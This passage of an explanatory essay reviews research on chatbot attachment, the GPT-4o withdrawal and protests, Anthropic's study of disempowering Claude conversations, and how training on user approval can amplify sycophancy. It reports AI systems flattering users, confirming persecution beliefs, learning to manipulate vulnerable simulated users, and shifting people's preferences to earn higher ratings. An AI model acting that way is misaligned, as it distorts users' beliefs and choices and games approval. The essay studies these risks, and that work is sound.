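
Under the theory of addiction, the 23% who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less are the group of concern. The team estimated that one more person fell into this group for every 23 who used a warm model instead of a cold one, and one more for every 11 who discussed emotional topics with a warm model instead of politics with a cold one. The published figures imply that the group included about 25% of people with warm models and about 21% of those with cold ones, or roughly 27% against 18% in the second comparison. Most people who followed this pattern with a warm model would therefore probably have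 done so with a cold one too.

The classification is also broad, because the main analysis used only the direction of each trend. The 23% includes someone whose enjoyment fell by a point while their Friday sadness rose by a point. Kirk and colleagues describe the pattern as a signal of dependency formation, but a small rise in Friday sadness is at most an early sign of dependence. The team also did not ask whether these people wished they wanted the chatbot less. Anyone who wished that would have a problem of weak resolve, so only the rest could have lost the wish to stop.

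The largest group (45%) came to like and want the chatbot more. The simplest explanation is that they enjoyed it and so wanted more of it, as people do with a new sport. They may also have become less willing to give it up, but the only reason to think they were making a mistake, based on the trial, is that wellbeing did not improve on average.

### Whether use produced the wish

This trial is the closest experimental evidence that using AI can itself create the wish to go on using it. METR's developers had chosen their own tools, but this trial assigned the warm model at random, so people who already liked the idea of an AI companion could not pick it. The researchers also asked about the wish before and after. Among people who had only one session, warmth made a difference of just 1.3 points to the wish a month later, which was not statistically significant, so a month of use seems to have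 had an effect that one conversation did not.

However, the main trial randomly assigned people to a type of chatbot but not to an amount of use. Everyone in it talked to an AI every weekday, and the comparison with a single session depends on two groups that the researchers recruited separately. The month-long group answered the question about future companionship on the last day, while the single-session group answered about a month after their only conversation. The effect of a month of use might have been just as small if the researchers had waited another month to ask.

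People may also have learned something rather than changed what they wanted. Someone who has never told a chatbot about a quarrel with her sister can discover that doing so is comforting. Such learning could explain much of the effect of emotional topics. It is a less plausible explanation for the effect of warmth, because people did not rate the warm models as more helpful. They did feel about 10 points better understood by the warm models, although that feeling faded during the month.

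Warm models also changed how participants saw the chatbot, moving them 14 points along a scale from "more like a tool" to "more like a friend", though on average they still saw it as closer to a tool. Their belief that AI systems are really conscious rose by about 5 points, which did not happen after a single session. Beliefs like these could make it harder to go back, since giving up the chatbot may feel more like losing a friend.

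All these effects are modest, and the chatbot was Llama 3.1 70B, an open model far smaller than the leading systems of 2025. A more capable companion might hold people's interest for longer, or they might tire of it in the same way. The trial also measured intentions that participants had no chance to act on, because the researchers told them the servers were about to shut down. The researchers offered an unpaid goodbye conversation, and 44% accepted. The odds of accepting were about twice as high after a month as after a single session. But on average, people who used warm models were not significantly more likely to say goodbye than people who used cold ones, and some people who say goodbye to a chatbot are probably just being polite.

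### Similar trials published in 2026

No team has repeated the trial exactly, but several have tested parts of it. The closest test is *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026). In two experiments, people chose whether to discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or with another participant, then talked for five minutes with one or the other, assigned at random regardless of their choice. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person.

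Most of the gap in preference for AI between the two groups came from people who warmed to human company after trying it, rather than from AI winning people over. Of the 529 people who talked to an AI, 358 (68%) had wanted one at the start, and the conversation raised that share by only two or three percentage points. Of the 415 who talked to a person, 258 (62%) had wanted an AI at the start, and that share fell by about 17 points. They found the stranger less judgmental than they had expected. Some reluctance to go back to people may therefore depend on a mistaken expectation that one good conversation can correct, but someone who always chooses the chatbot will never have that conversation.

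Shi and colleagues also analysed a 28-day trial, run with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The share who would choose AI to discuss personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%. It rose from 31.6% to 43.2% among people assigned to personal topics and from 24.9% to 34.4% among those free to talk about anything, but hardly changed among those assigned to non-personal topics (20.2% to 19.0%). This agrees with the effect of emotional topics in Kirk and colleagues' trial. It suggests that people who use AI daily come to want it for the things they have used it for, rather than for everything.

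The evidence is weaker than it looks because most of the 2,539 people who enrolled in the trial dropped out or failed the researchers' checks. The groups also began 11 points apart in their preference for AI, a larger gap than random assignment would normally leave, so they may have lost different kinds of people. The analysis adjusted for the starting preference but could not adjust for every other difference that might have come with it.

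Flattery may weaken the wish to go back by making human contact seem worse. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 people, comparing a chatbot that affirmed users' views with a neutral one. People with the affirming chatbot were nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from close friends and family. They were slightly less satisfied with their real social contacts than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but did not spend less time with other people. In a separate experiment, a single affirming conversation led people to expect that a friend, partner or relative would take more effort to understand them. Liu and colleagues similarly suggested that quick answers make ordinary effort at work feel excessive. The effects are small, and because they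 come from comparing two chatbots, they don't show how using AI compares with not using it.

The evidence on memory is consistent so far. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. How close people felt to it depended more on repeated contact than on whether it used personal information about them. As in the British trial, everyone used a chatbot, so the study can't show how people would have felt without one.

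### When people were free to carry on

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or playing *New York Times* word games such as Wordle. The chatbot was still available after the trial ended. Four weeks later, 65 people from each group answered a follow-up survey. Fourteen of the chatbot users (22%) had kept using Replika after the trial, compared with 40 of the word-game players (62%) who had kept playing. Six people said they were still using Replika when surveyed, and 26 were still playing.

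The two trials are compatible, because a person can report a slightly stronger wish for AI companionship and still not bother to open the app. But the comparison with word games is a reason to worry less about chatbots. After three weeks of daily use, most people stopped using a product designed for attachment, while far more kept playing the word games. Word games are a demanding comparison, since they give people a fresh reason to come back each day, and some participants may have been playing them before the trial. Guingrich and Graziano's sample was also small, and participants reported their own use. Their result is strong evidence against the idea that chatbots are unusually habit-forming for everyone, but it cannot rule out that a few people find them very hard to give up.

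Even people who chose to use an AI companion often stop. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and followed up about a year later. Of the 439 who replied the second time, 108 no longer used chatbots at all. We don't know how many of those who didn't reply had also quit, and people who had quit may have been less interested in answering.

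Some people do struggle to stop. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) draws on Reddit posts in which users described relapsing after trying to give up chatbots. Such posts cannot show how common the problem is, and psychologists disagree about whether to call it addiction. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies, which found that people form personally meaningful bonds with robots and chatbots but found no adequate evidence of true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. Trials that recruit from the general population are also poorly suited to finding the most attached users, such as those who protested when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o.

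## OpenAI's two attempts to withdraw GPT-4o

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, from May 2024 to August 2025, according to Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). OpenAI then tried to withdraw it but backed down after protests. It withdrew the model in February 2026. Neither attempt was technically hard, because the model ran on OpenAI's own servers. The resistance came from users who relied on GPT-4o or had grown fond of it.

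### From the April rollback to the retirement

OpenAI had already reversed one change to GPT-4o without much trouble. On 25 April 2025 it released an update that made the model fawn on users. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. It named emotional over-reliance as one of the risks. Three days after the release, it began restoring the earlier version. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction when learning from their feedback. Few people can have grown attached to the update in three days, and the rollback returned them to a model they already knew.

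On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5, made it the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. People had been using GPT-4o for over a year. The launch demonstration included a eulogy that GPT-4o had written for itself at the company's request. Users protested on Reddit and on X, under the hashtag #Keep4o. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied, "ok, we hear you all on 4o". He said that paying users could keep the model and that OpenAI would watch how many of them used it before deciding when to retire it. GovTech's *How many people have signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o?* (2026) says GPT-4o returned less than 24 hours after its removal, but other accounts say it took a few days.

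Users regained access to GPT-4o, but it was not quite the same as before. In late September OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT might switch to another model when a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional topics, regardless of which model the user had picked. People who talked to GPT-4o about their feelings were the most likely to notice.

GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT for about six months after the first protest. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compares reactions to the switch across languages, considers why companies might keep a model that inspires attachment for longer than is technically optimal. The delay also helped users who had told OpenAI they needed time to move their work to a newer model.

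On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced in *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that its newer models now offered the warmth and creative help that users had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. This time it went ahead, although business customers could keep using GPT-4o in their custom chatbots until 3 April.

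The announcement did not mention the lawsuits against the company. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI) reports in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) that families began suing OpenAI in August 2025. Seven more suits followed together in November, alleging that GPT-4o had manipulated users' emotions over long conversations. These are allegations, and a handful of cases cannot show how common such harm was. But the lawsuits gave OpenAI a reason to withdraw the model regardless of how many people liked it.

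OpenAI has not explained why protest worked in August and failed in February. By February the company had a warmer replacement, fewer people were using GPT-4o, and users got two weeks' notice. Any of these might explain the different outcome. Users' protests delayed the withdrawal, but the decision remained OpenAI's throughout, and neither the users who wanted to keep GPT-4o nor the families who blamed it for harm had the power to make it.

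### What the protesters had lost

Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University studied the first protest in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a paper for the CHI conference on human-computer interaction. She collected 1,482 English-language #Keep4o posts that 381 accounts published on X between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers checked every post for signs of ten kinds of reliance or attachment.

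About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion. One user had named the chatbot Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." About 13% showed what Lai calls instrumental dependency, and 6% of all posts showed both. Lai's examples of instrumental dependency are people who had built their work around the model, such as a creative professional who called it a business partner. However, only 55 posts (3.7%) mentioned productivity or handing over tasks. Most of the other posts counted as instrumental dependency must have qualified because their writers felt valued or understood by the model, which sounds closer to attachment than to dependence for work. The 27% and 13% figures therefore probably understate how much the protest was about companionship.

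These are shares of posts, not of users. The ten most active accounts wrote 28% of the posts, and more than half of all posts showed none of the ten signs.

Lai also argues that private grief became a public campaign because OpenAI had taken away people's choice. To test this, she searched the posts for phrases about losing a choice, graded from mild ("suddenly changed") to coercive ("forced"), and separately for the language of rights. Of the 31 posts with coercive phrases, 16 (52%) also used the language of rights, compared with about 15% of the other posts. Grief and betrayal were no more common in the coercive group than elsewhere. Lai infers that feeling forced into the change led people to demand rights, rather than to grieve more.

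The idea is plausible, but the test is weak. Thirty-one posts is a very small group, as Lai acknowledges. Her search found only about a tenth of the posts that human readers judged to be about losing a choice, so the comparison group included many people making the same complaint in other words. The two sets of phrases also seem to overlap, since her examples of coercive wording include "removed without consent" and those of rights language include "consent". Above all, a single set of posts from nine days cannot show that a sense of coercion came before the demand for rights. Some people may simply express both at once.

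Wu's larger study covers the movement from August 2025 to March 2026, using 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts in 38 languages. Wu sorted the posts with GPT-4o mini and has so far checked only part of the results against human judgment. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship, 31% its style and the quality of its replies, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equal substitute. A post could give two reasons. Among posts that made a demand, 46% asked OpenAI to explain itself and take responsibility, and 42% asked for the model back.

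### The users' own case

Many protesters made a modest request. The petition *Let Users Choose* supported technological progress and asked only that GPT-4o remain as an optional older model. Its supporters thought they knew their own needs. In comments on *4o*, a Change.org page that gathers petition supporters, a writer with a spinal cord injury said GPT-4o got their writing back on track after they had feared their mind was failing. The campaign *Open Source GPT-4o* argued that the model had served as assistive technology for many autistic and other neurodivergent people. In Wu's data, about 13% of the posts that made a demand objected to users being treated as addicted, deluded or otherwise not worth listening to.

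Paying users also felt that OpenAI had broken its word. *Keep GPT‑4o as a Separate Legacy Model*, an earlier petition against rerouting, quoted Altman's "Treat adult users like adults" and a company statement that paying customers would keep access. Altman had reserved the right to retire the model later, so the promise was weaker than some users remembered. But their complaint about rerouting was fair, because customers who pick one model reasonably expect to get it.

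It is harder to say whether OpenAI ignored the users who objected. It brought GPT-4o back once and, by its own account, used their feedback to make GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 warmer, but it gave them no part in the final decision.

Critics saw the users' affection as a reason for concern. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reported one critic's argument that GPT-4o had become so good at catering to people's preferences that it led them to resist its retirement. If the critic is right, the protest is a nearly pure example of a change that removes people's wish to undo it. But people also campaign to save a good doctor or a local library, and those campaigns aren't usually taken as proof of manipulation. The users' posts can't settle the question because they show how people felt after months of use, not how they came to feel that way. The month-long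 trial by Kirk and colleagues gives the critic some support, since a warm manner increased people's wish for AI companionship, but only by a few points, a much weaker effect than grief over losing a model.

Another, more ordinary explanation is that users hate change, a lesson Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* takes from the people who run Google Docs. Removing any popular feature would probably have caused some protest. But dislike of change explains the first days of anger better than it explains a campaign that was still going 14 months later.

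*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical assessment of successive GPT models, disputes the common complaint that newer models were colder and suggests that the protest can be read as grief rather than a sober judgment of what users had lost. But grieving people can still be right about what they miss. Users may have called the new models cold because of something other than empathy, such as added safeguards that, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported, discouraged the kinds of relationship they had formed with GPT-4o.

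By January 2026 OpenAI was offering these users a substitute with adjustable warmth, and some still declined it. Those users knew they had an alternative, but they may still have been able to weigh reasons for giving GPT-4o up. They may have heard about the flattery and the lawsuits and concluded, rightly or wrongly, that the danger did not apply to them.

### How many people still wanted it

OpenAI's figure of 0.1% is as poor a guide to what people wanted as the number of users who hide their like counts, because GPT-5 or a successor had been the default since August 2025. Free users could not choose GPT-4o, and the petition *Save GPT-4o* complained that ChatGPT kept switching paying users away from it. If one user in twenty paid for ChatGPT, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice.

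The number of people is also uncertain, because OpenAI did not specify which users it was counting. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimated about 100,000, assuming 100 million daily users. Platformer reported that ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users around the time of the first protest, and 0.1% of those would be 700,000. Either way, the objectors were a tiny share of the audience, but there were enough of them to protest loudly. When Altman appeared on a live podcast in early February, the host said that thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving in the chat.

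Far fewer people took part in anything more organised. The main petition had 21,900 signatures in February and 23,930 by 11 October, 量子位 reported, so it almost stopped growing once the model was gone. Another petition, *Save GPT-4o*, asked OpenAI to publish the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for non-commercial use and had 472 signatures. About thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters on 28 February, bringing hundreds of paper cranes.

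Even allowing generously for the effect of defaults, most people who had used GPT-4o for more than a year do not seem to have tried to keep it. Many free users may have missed it without saying so, but paying users only had to pick it from a menu, and few did. Evidence from trials also suggests that most people find a chatbot fairly easy to leave and that only a minority become strongly attached.

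### After the retirement

Some users tried to rebuild GPT-4o. OpenAI still offered it through its API, a paid service that lets other software use the company's models, and Quiroz-Gutierrez described people using the API to set up their own versions. Four days after the retirement, Wu notes, OpenAI also removed from the API the version that ChatGPT had been using, which left only older ones. Other users planned to imitate GPT-4o with open models such as DeepSeek-V3, which anyone can download. They could not expect an exact copy. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"* reports that, according to an OpenAI developer, a model's personality varies by chance with each training run, so even the company could not recreate GPT-4o's personality by training again.

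Other users seem to have become attached to a newer model as well. *Restore legacy GPT-4o and 5.1 access for ChatGPT Plus users* asked for the return of both GPT-4o and GPT-5.1. OpenAI had released GPT-5.1 in November 2025 and retired it from ChatGPT the following March. Supporters described both models as part of the "digital safe spaces" they had built. If they became that attached to a successor within four months, GPT-4o was less irreplaceable to them than many of the August posts suggested.

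It is not clear how many people moved on, or how quickly. Lai found few accounts of users moving to other services, and only 2.3% of the posts Wu could interpret were mainly about alternatives. But people who no longer want to save GPT-4o are unlikely to post under a hashtag for saving it, and Wu's data end about six weeks after the retirement. The closure of an earlier companion app, Soulmate AI, gives some idea of the range of reactions. Lai cites research by Jaime Banks, who found that users who thought of their companion as portable tried to "reincarnate" it on another service, while those who thought it was bound to the app grieved as if it had died.

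The remaining campaigners have asked for less and less. In August 2025 they wanted the model back, in September they wanted OpenAI to stop substituting other models for it, and by February some wanted its weights. In July 2026 a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group also asked for the weights, or at least a promise not to delete them. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had made such a promise about its own models in November 2025. 量子位 reported in October that OpenAI had not responded.

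A few of them can still use GPT-4o, but OpenAI plans to shut down the last two versions in the standard API on 14 January 2027. It gave three months' notice, although its policy promises at least six for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less. After the shutdown, only OpenAI will be able to restore GPT-4o to general use, and only while it keeps the weights.

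## Claude conversations that users rate highly, and training on approval

The people who campaigned for GPT-4o were a small and unusually devoted group, so their posts give little idea of what ordinary chatbot conversations are like. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week of December 2025. Conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions were rare, but when users rated them, they approved more often than usual. Developers use ratings like these to train new models, which may then do more of whatever people approved of.

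### Beliefs, value judgments and actions

Sharma and McCain's team considers people situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. One example is someone deciding whether to support a development project that would clear a forest. An AI system might convince them that the land is poor scrub when endangered species live there. It might press them to rank economic needs above the forest when they care more about the forest. Or they might know the facts and their own values, but have the AI write their public comment and send something that misstates their view.

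Losing a skill is not by itself disempowerment in this sense. People who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS are not disempowered. Deferring to someone is not disempowerment by itself either, since children defer to their parents and adults sometimes choose to hand over authority.

A transcript seldom shows what someone really values, so Sharma and colleagues measured disempowerment potential, meaning whether a conversation could lead to distorted beliefs, judgments or actions. They compare it to a visit to the doctor. The doctor controls the patient's access to medicine and much of what the patient knows about the illness, so the potential is always there, even if a good doctor does no harm.

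To protect privacy, AI models read the conversations in place of the researchers. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion. For value judgments, "none" meant that Claude helped users clarify their own values, and "severe" meant that users systematically handed moral judgment over to it. Opus also rated users' vulnerability, attachment to the AI, dependence on it, and treatment of it as an authority, all of which might make distortion worse. More than 95% of these ratings were within one level of human ratings. That is a loose test on a four-level scale, because a "moderate" and a "severe" would count as agreeing. The team presents its figures as a broad picture, not as precise rates.

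### Rare overall, common in personal matters

A summary published by Anthropic gives these approximate rates.

| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, 100 million chatbot conversations a day would include about 76,000 such cases.

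The overall rates depend heavily on what people use Claude for. About 40% of the conversations involved software development, and fewer than 1% of those had moderate or severe potential of any kind. Sharma and colleagues put the share at about 8% for relationships and lifestyle, although the chart on the company's website shows about 9.5%. The share was roughly 5% both for health and for society and culture.

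Users had mostly asked for the responses they got. Some told Claude stories of surveillance and persecution, and it answered with words like "CONFIRMED". Others asked what to text a romantic interest, and Claude gave them the exact wording, the emojis and advice to wait three or four hours before sending it. Few users pushed back. Anthropic describes these conversations as people voluntarily giving up their agency while Claude goes along with it.

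About one conversation in 2,500 showed severe dependence. Some of these people kept returning to Claude after saying they meant to act on their own, which is a problem of weak resolve. Others dismissed therapy or their families as useless to them, which is closer to no longer wanting to go back.

To see whether such conversations were becoming more common, the team analyzed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025. People were discussing personal matters more, but that doesn't fully explain the rise, because the share also rose within the riskiest topics. The timing roughly matches the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the rise took several months, and a new model alone would probably have caused a sudden jump. Users may also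 have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Better models also give people fewer ordinary failures to complain about, which would make the remaining conversations a larger share of the total. Sharma and colleagues could not distinguish between these explanations.

### What users approved of and what they regretted

Rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion had a higher thumbs-up rate than the average rated conversation. This held for all three kinds of distortion and across topics, so harsher ratings for faulty code than for advice don't fully explain it. But few users leave ratings, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a reply that challenged them.

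Some transcripts showed that a distortion had probably happened. In the December sample, 0.048% of conversations contained signs that a user had adopted a false belief, and 0.018% contained signs that a user had acted against their own values. One group of about 50 users had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had written or coached, and many regretted it immediately. Some wrote "It wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition."

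Among the rated conversations, approval fell below average when there were signs that a user's actions or value judgments had been distorted. This drop is partly built into the method, because the classifier identified these cases partly by expressions of regret, and users who express regret are unlikely to give a thumbs-up. The result for false beliefs is more informative. Users who had adopted false beliefs still gave a thumbs-up at an above-average rate, and most showed no regret.

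A user whom Claude has wrongly assured that his colleagues are spying on him has a stronger reason to rely on Claude less than someone who regrets sending a message, but unlike that person, he does not know it. Of the five reasons for leaving an option unused, his is that he has not noticed why he should use it. His thumbs-up looks the same as one from a user whom Claude has helped.

These data don't show how much harm Claude did. Claude may confidently tell a woman that her partner is manipulating her and be right. The team also saw only single conversations, so it could not tell whether someone who asked for a script was panicking that evening or asks every day, or how many people were behind the flagged conversations. Ratings also can't show where a preference for deferring came from. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their findings "could also reflect a robust human desire to defer".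 A man who always asked his sister what to do, and now asks Claude, may be doing what he has always wanted. A thumbs-up also doesn't show that a user will come back, because how much people like something and how much they want more of it can differ, as they did for some people in Kirk and colleagues' trial.

### How approval becomes training

After a model has learned from large amounts of text, developers adjust it using feedback. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of replies, and a second model, called a preference model or reward model, learns to predict which they will choose. The developers then train the chatbot to produce replies that this second model scores highly. They now also train on written principles and AI-generated examples, but human feedback is still central. If use changes what people approve of, the process could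 become a loop:

1. Developers train a model partly on what people approve of.
2. People approve of some replies that make them more dependent, such as those that agree with them or take decisions off their hands.
3. Using the model shifts what people approve of.
4. Developers train the next model on the shifted approval.

OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025 is a real example of the first two steps. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down as a reward signal, and it believes this helped weaken the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update liked it, but some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it because of the users' reactions and later called that the wrong decision.

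Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on preferences has this effect. In their idealised version, training multiplies the probability of each reply by a factor that grows exponentially with the reply's reward, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. In an invented example, a model agrees with a user's false belief in 20% of its replies, and agreeing earns enough extra reward to double the odds of agreement. Agreement would rise to 33% after one round of training and 50% after a second. If the model agreed only 1% of the time, one round would raise that to about 2%, so training has little effect on a model that rarely agrees with false beliefs.

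Agreement earns extra reward if the people comparing replies tend to favour it. In computational tests, Shapira and colleagues found that such reward gaps were common and that behaviour drifted in every set-up they considered. They propose penalising agreement just enough to stop training from increasing it. This should help when a user holds a false belief, but help less when someone asks whether to leave her husband, because nobody can mark the answer right or wrong.

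Training on approval can also teach a model which users to manipulate. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on ratings from AI-simulated users. In one setting, the users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by things like drugs or theft. The model learned to encourage the users who rewarded encouragement, even when they made up only 2% of the total, and it behaved properly with everyone else. The researchers had described the 2% as gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, and the model identified them from such cues. Using another AI to filter bad conversations out of the training data helped somewhat, but sometimes produced subtler manipulation.

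The experiment shows what a model can learn from misguided ratings, but it doesn't measure how many real people give them. Some Claude users kept approving of its responses after adopting false beliefs, which suggests that some people do give such ratings.

Training on Anthropic's preference model seems to encourage disempowering replies less than training on users' raw ratings would. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts, with Claude's help, designed to tempt a model into disempowering replies, and collected 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then had a preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, pick the best from larger and larger sets. The share of disempowering replies among its picks hardly changed as the sets grew. The test used artificial prompts and an inconsistent grader, but it suggests that this kind of training does little to encourage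 or discourage such replies.

The third step has the least evidence. Kirk and colleagues found that a month with a warm chatbot raised people's wish for AI companionship by a few points. *Who's in Charge?* cites an experiment in which writing with an opinionated AI shifted the opinions in what people wrote. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes a feedback loop in which models learn from people's preferences while influencing them. But none of this work has followed the same users and a real chatbot through all four steps. The rise in flagged conversations over 2025 is consistent with the loop, but also with the other explanations.

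### When preferences change along the way

Researchers usually describe an AI system's task as a Markov decision process, in which the system receives a score for each action under a fixed rule and aims for the highest total. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Foote and colleagues let the scoring rule depend on a person's state of mind, which the system's actions can change. The same action can then earn one score from the person as she is now and another from the person she becomes. They call a case normatively ambiguous when no course of action is best by every scoring rule the person could come to have.

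An example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Maya often has to write difficult messages to her family. Her AI assistant can coach her, by asking what she wants to say and commenting on her drafts, or it can write the messages for her. At first she values a year of coaching at 6 and a year of ready-made messages at 4, because she wants her family to hear from her. After a year of ready-made messages, coaching feels like a chore, and she values it at 2 and ready-made messages at 9. A year of coaching would not change her preferences.

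| Preferences used to score the two years | Coach her both years | Write for her both years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Her original ones | 6 + 6 = 12 | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| Her changed ones | 2 + 2 = 4 | 9 + 9 = 18 |
| Those she holds at the time | 6 + 6 = 12 | 4 + 9 = 13 |

Having the assistant coach her scores highest by her original preferences, while having it write for her scores highest by her changed ones. Writing for her also leads by one point when scored by her satisfaction at the time. Switching after the first year, in either direction, scores 10 by her original preferences and 11 by her changed ones, so it isn't the best option by either.

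An assistant that maximised the ratings Maya gave at the time, and looked two years ahead, would write her messages even though she would rather it didn't in the first year. If it looked only one year ahead, it would coach her. The further ahead it looked, the more it would gain in ratings by changing her preferences. Over five years, writing scores 40 and coaching 30. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for simple cases in which preferences can change only once. If the changed person would give sufficiently higher ratings on average, a system that plans far enough ahead will bring the change about.

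Making a system plan less far ahead does not reliably solve the problem. A recommender system that looks one step ahead will serve clickbait, because people click on it now and lose trust in the recommendations later. A system that looks further ahead can learn to avoid clickbait.

By the second year Maya could ask for coaching at any time, so the change is formally reversible. She doesn't ask, and given her current preferences, she is right not to.

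### Choosing whose preferences count

Maya's numbers also fit a man whose assistant coaxes him into taking up swimming. At first he values a year on the sofa at 6 and a year of swimming at 4, and after a year in the pool he values them at 2 and 9. Most people would side with his later preferences, though they may side with Maya's original ones. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their own example, in which a system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. If the story changes and the mathematics stays the same, the influence can look desirable. Nobody can tell from the scores which preferences deserve to count, so somebody has to judge the change on other grounds.

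The team compares eight rules for choosing, and each has a serious weakness. Four of them show the range of the difficulty.

- Scoring by the original preferences can stop people from changing their minds for good reasons. A therapy chatbot would go on encouraging the unhealthy thoughts that a client endorsed on the first day.
- Scoring by the final preferences rewards a system for turning people into whoever is easiest to please. Carroll's team thinks ordinary training on human feedback resembles this, because people judge a reply after it has had its chance to persuade them.
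- Scoring by the preferences a person would have had without the AI requires a guess about a life that never happened. It also gives up on any improvement that the AI could have brought about.
- Scoring by one set of preferences that the designers consider correct leaves the decision to the designers.

A more cautious rule allows the assistant to do only what every version of the person would consider at least as good as its doing nothing. Suppose that managing without an assistant would score 11 over the two years by Maya's original preferences and 8 by her changed ones. Coaching scores only 4 by her changed preferences, so the rule excludes it. The rule also excludes writing for her and switching halfway, which score 8 and 10 by her original preferences. The assistant could only decline to help. Carroll's team acknowledges that this rule risks favoring inaction, which is itself a reference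 point. The team is still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change without a theory of how to do it.

The wording of a question can change the answer, so asking people what they want isn't a neutral starting point either. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), researchers reworded their questions so that people's answers would better fit the mathematical model used to learn from them. With one such model, the system learned a reward that better matched the intended goal, and with another the results were mixed. The researchers influenced people on purpose and knew the right answer, but nobody knows the right answer for Maya.

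### Proposals since 2024

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, respond to Carroll's team by accepting that AI will influence preferences and proposing limits on how it does so. A system should not set a person's short-term wants against their deeper commitments, shift their preferences too far or too fast compared with a baseline, or make factual errors worse. The person should endorse the outcome at the end. When the system is unsure what someone wants, it should keep their options open.

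Endorsement at the end would not protect the original Maya, because the changed Maya prefers ready-made messages by 18 to 4. The limit on influence could protect her, but only after someone had chosen the baseline and how much change to allow. Kanwal and Tran admit that this is a choice about values. They suggest that a human tutor may be the right comparison for a teaching system. They also say that comparing people with how they would have been if left alone fails those whose existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination.

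Their requirement to keep options open goes further than formal reversibility. The assistant must avoid narrowing what a person can do, and also their ability to revise their beliefs and values. So leaving a coaching button on Maya's screen would not be enough. But the proposal is an untested sketch and doesn't specify how to measure that ability.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical model of how generative models and people's preferences change each other. In each round, a model produces several outputs, people tend to pick the ones closest to their preferences, and the developer trains the next model on their picks. People's preferences then move part of the way towards the average of what the new model produces. If the developer trains only on these picks, an output with a large enough early advantage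 eventually becomes the only one the model produces, and people's preferences come to match it, which the team calls winner lock-in. Since the starting point decides which output wins, people's eventual satisfaction is not evidence that the best one won.

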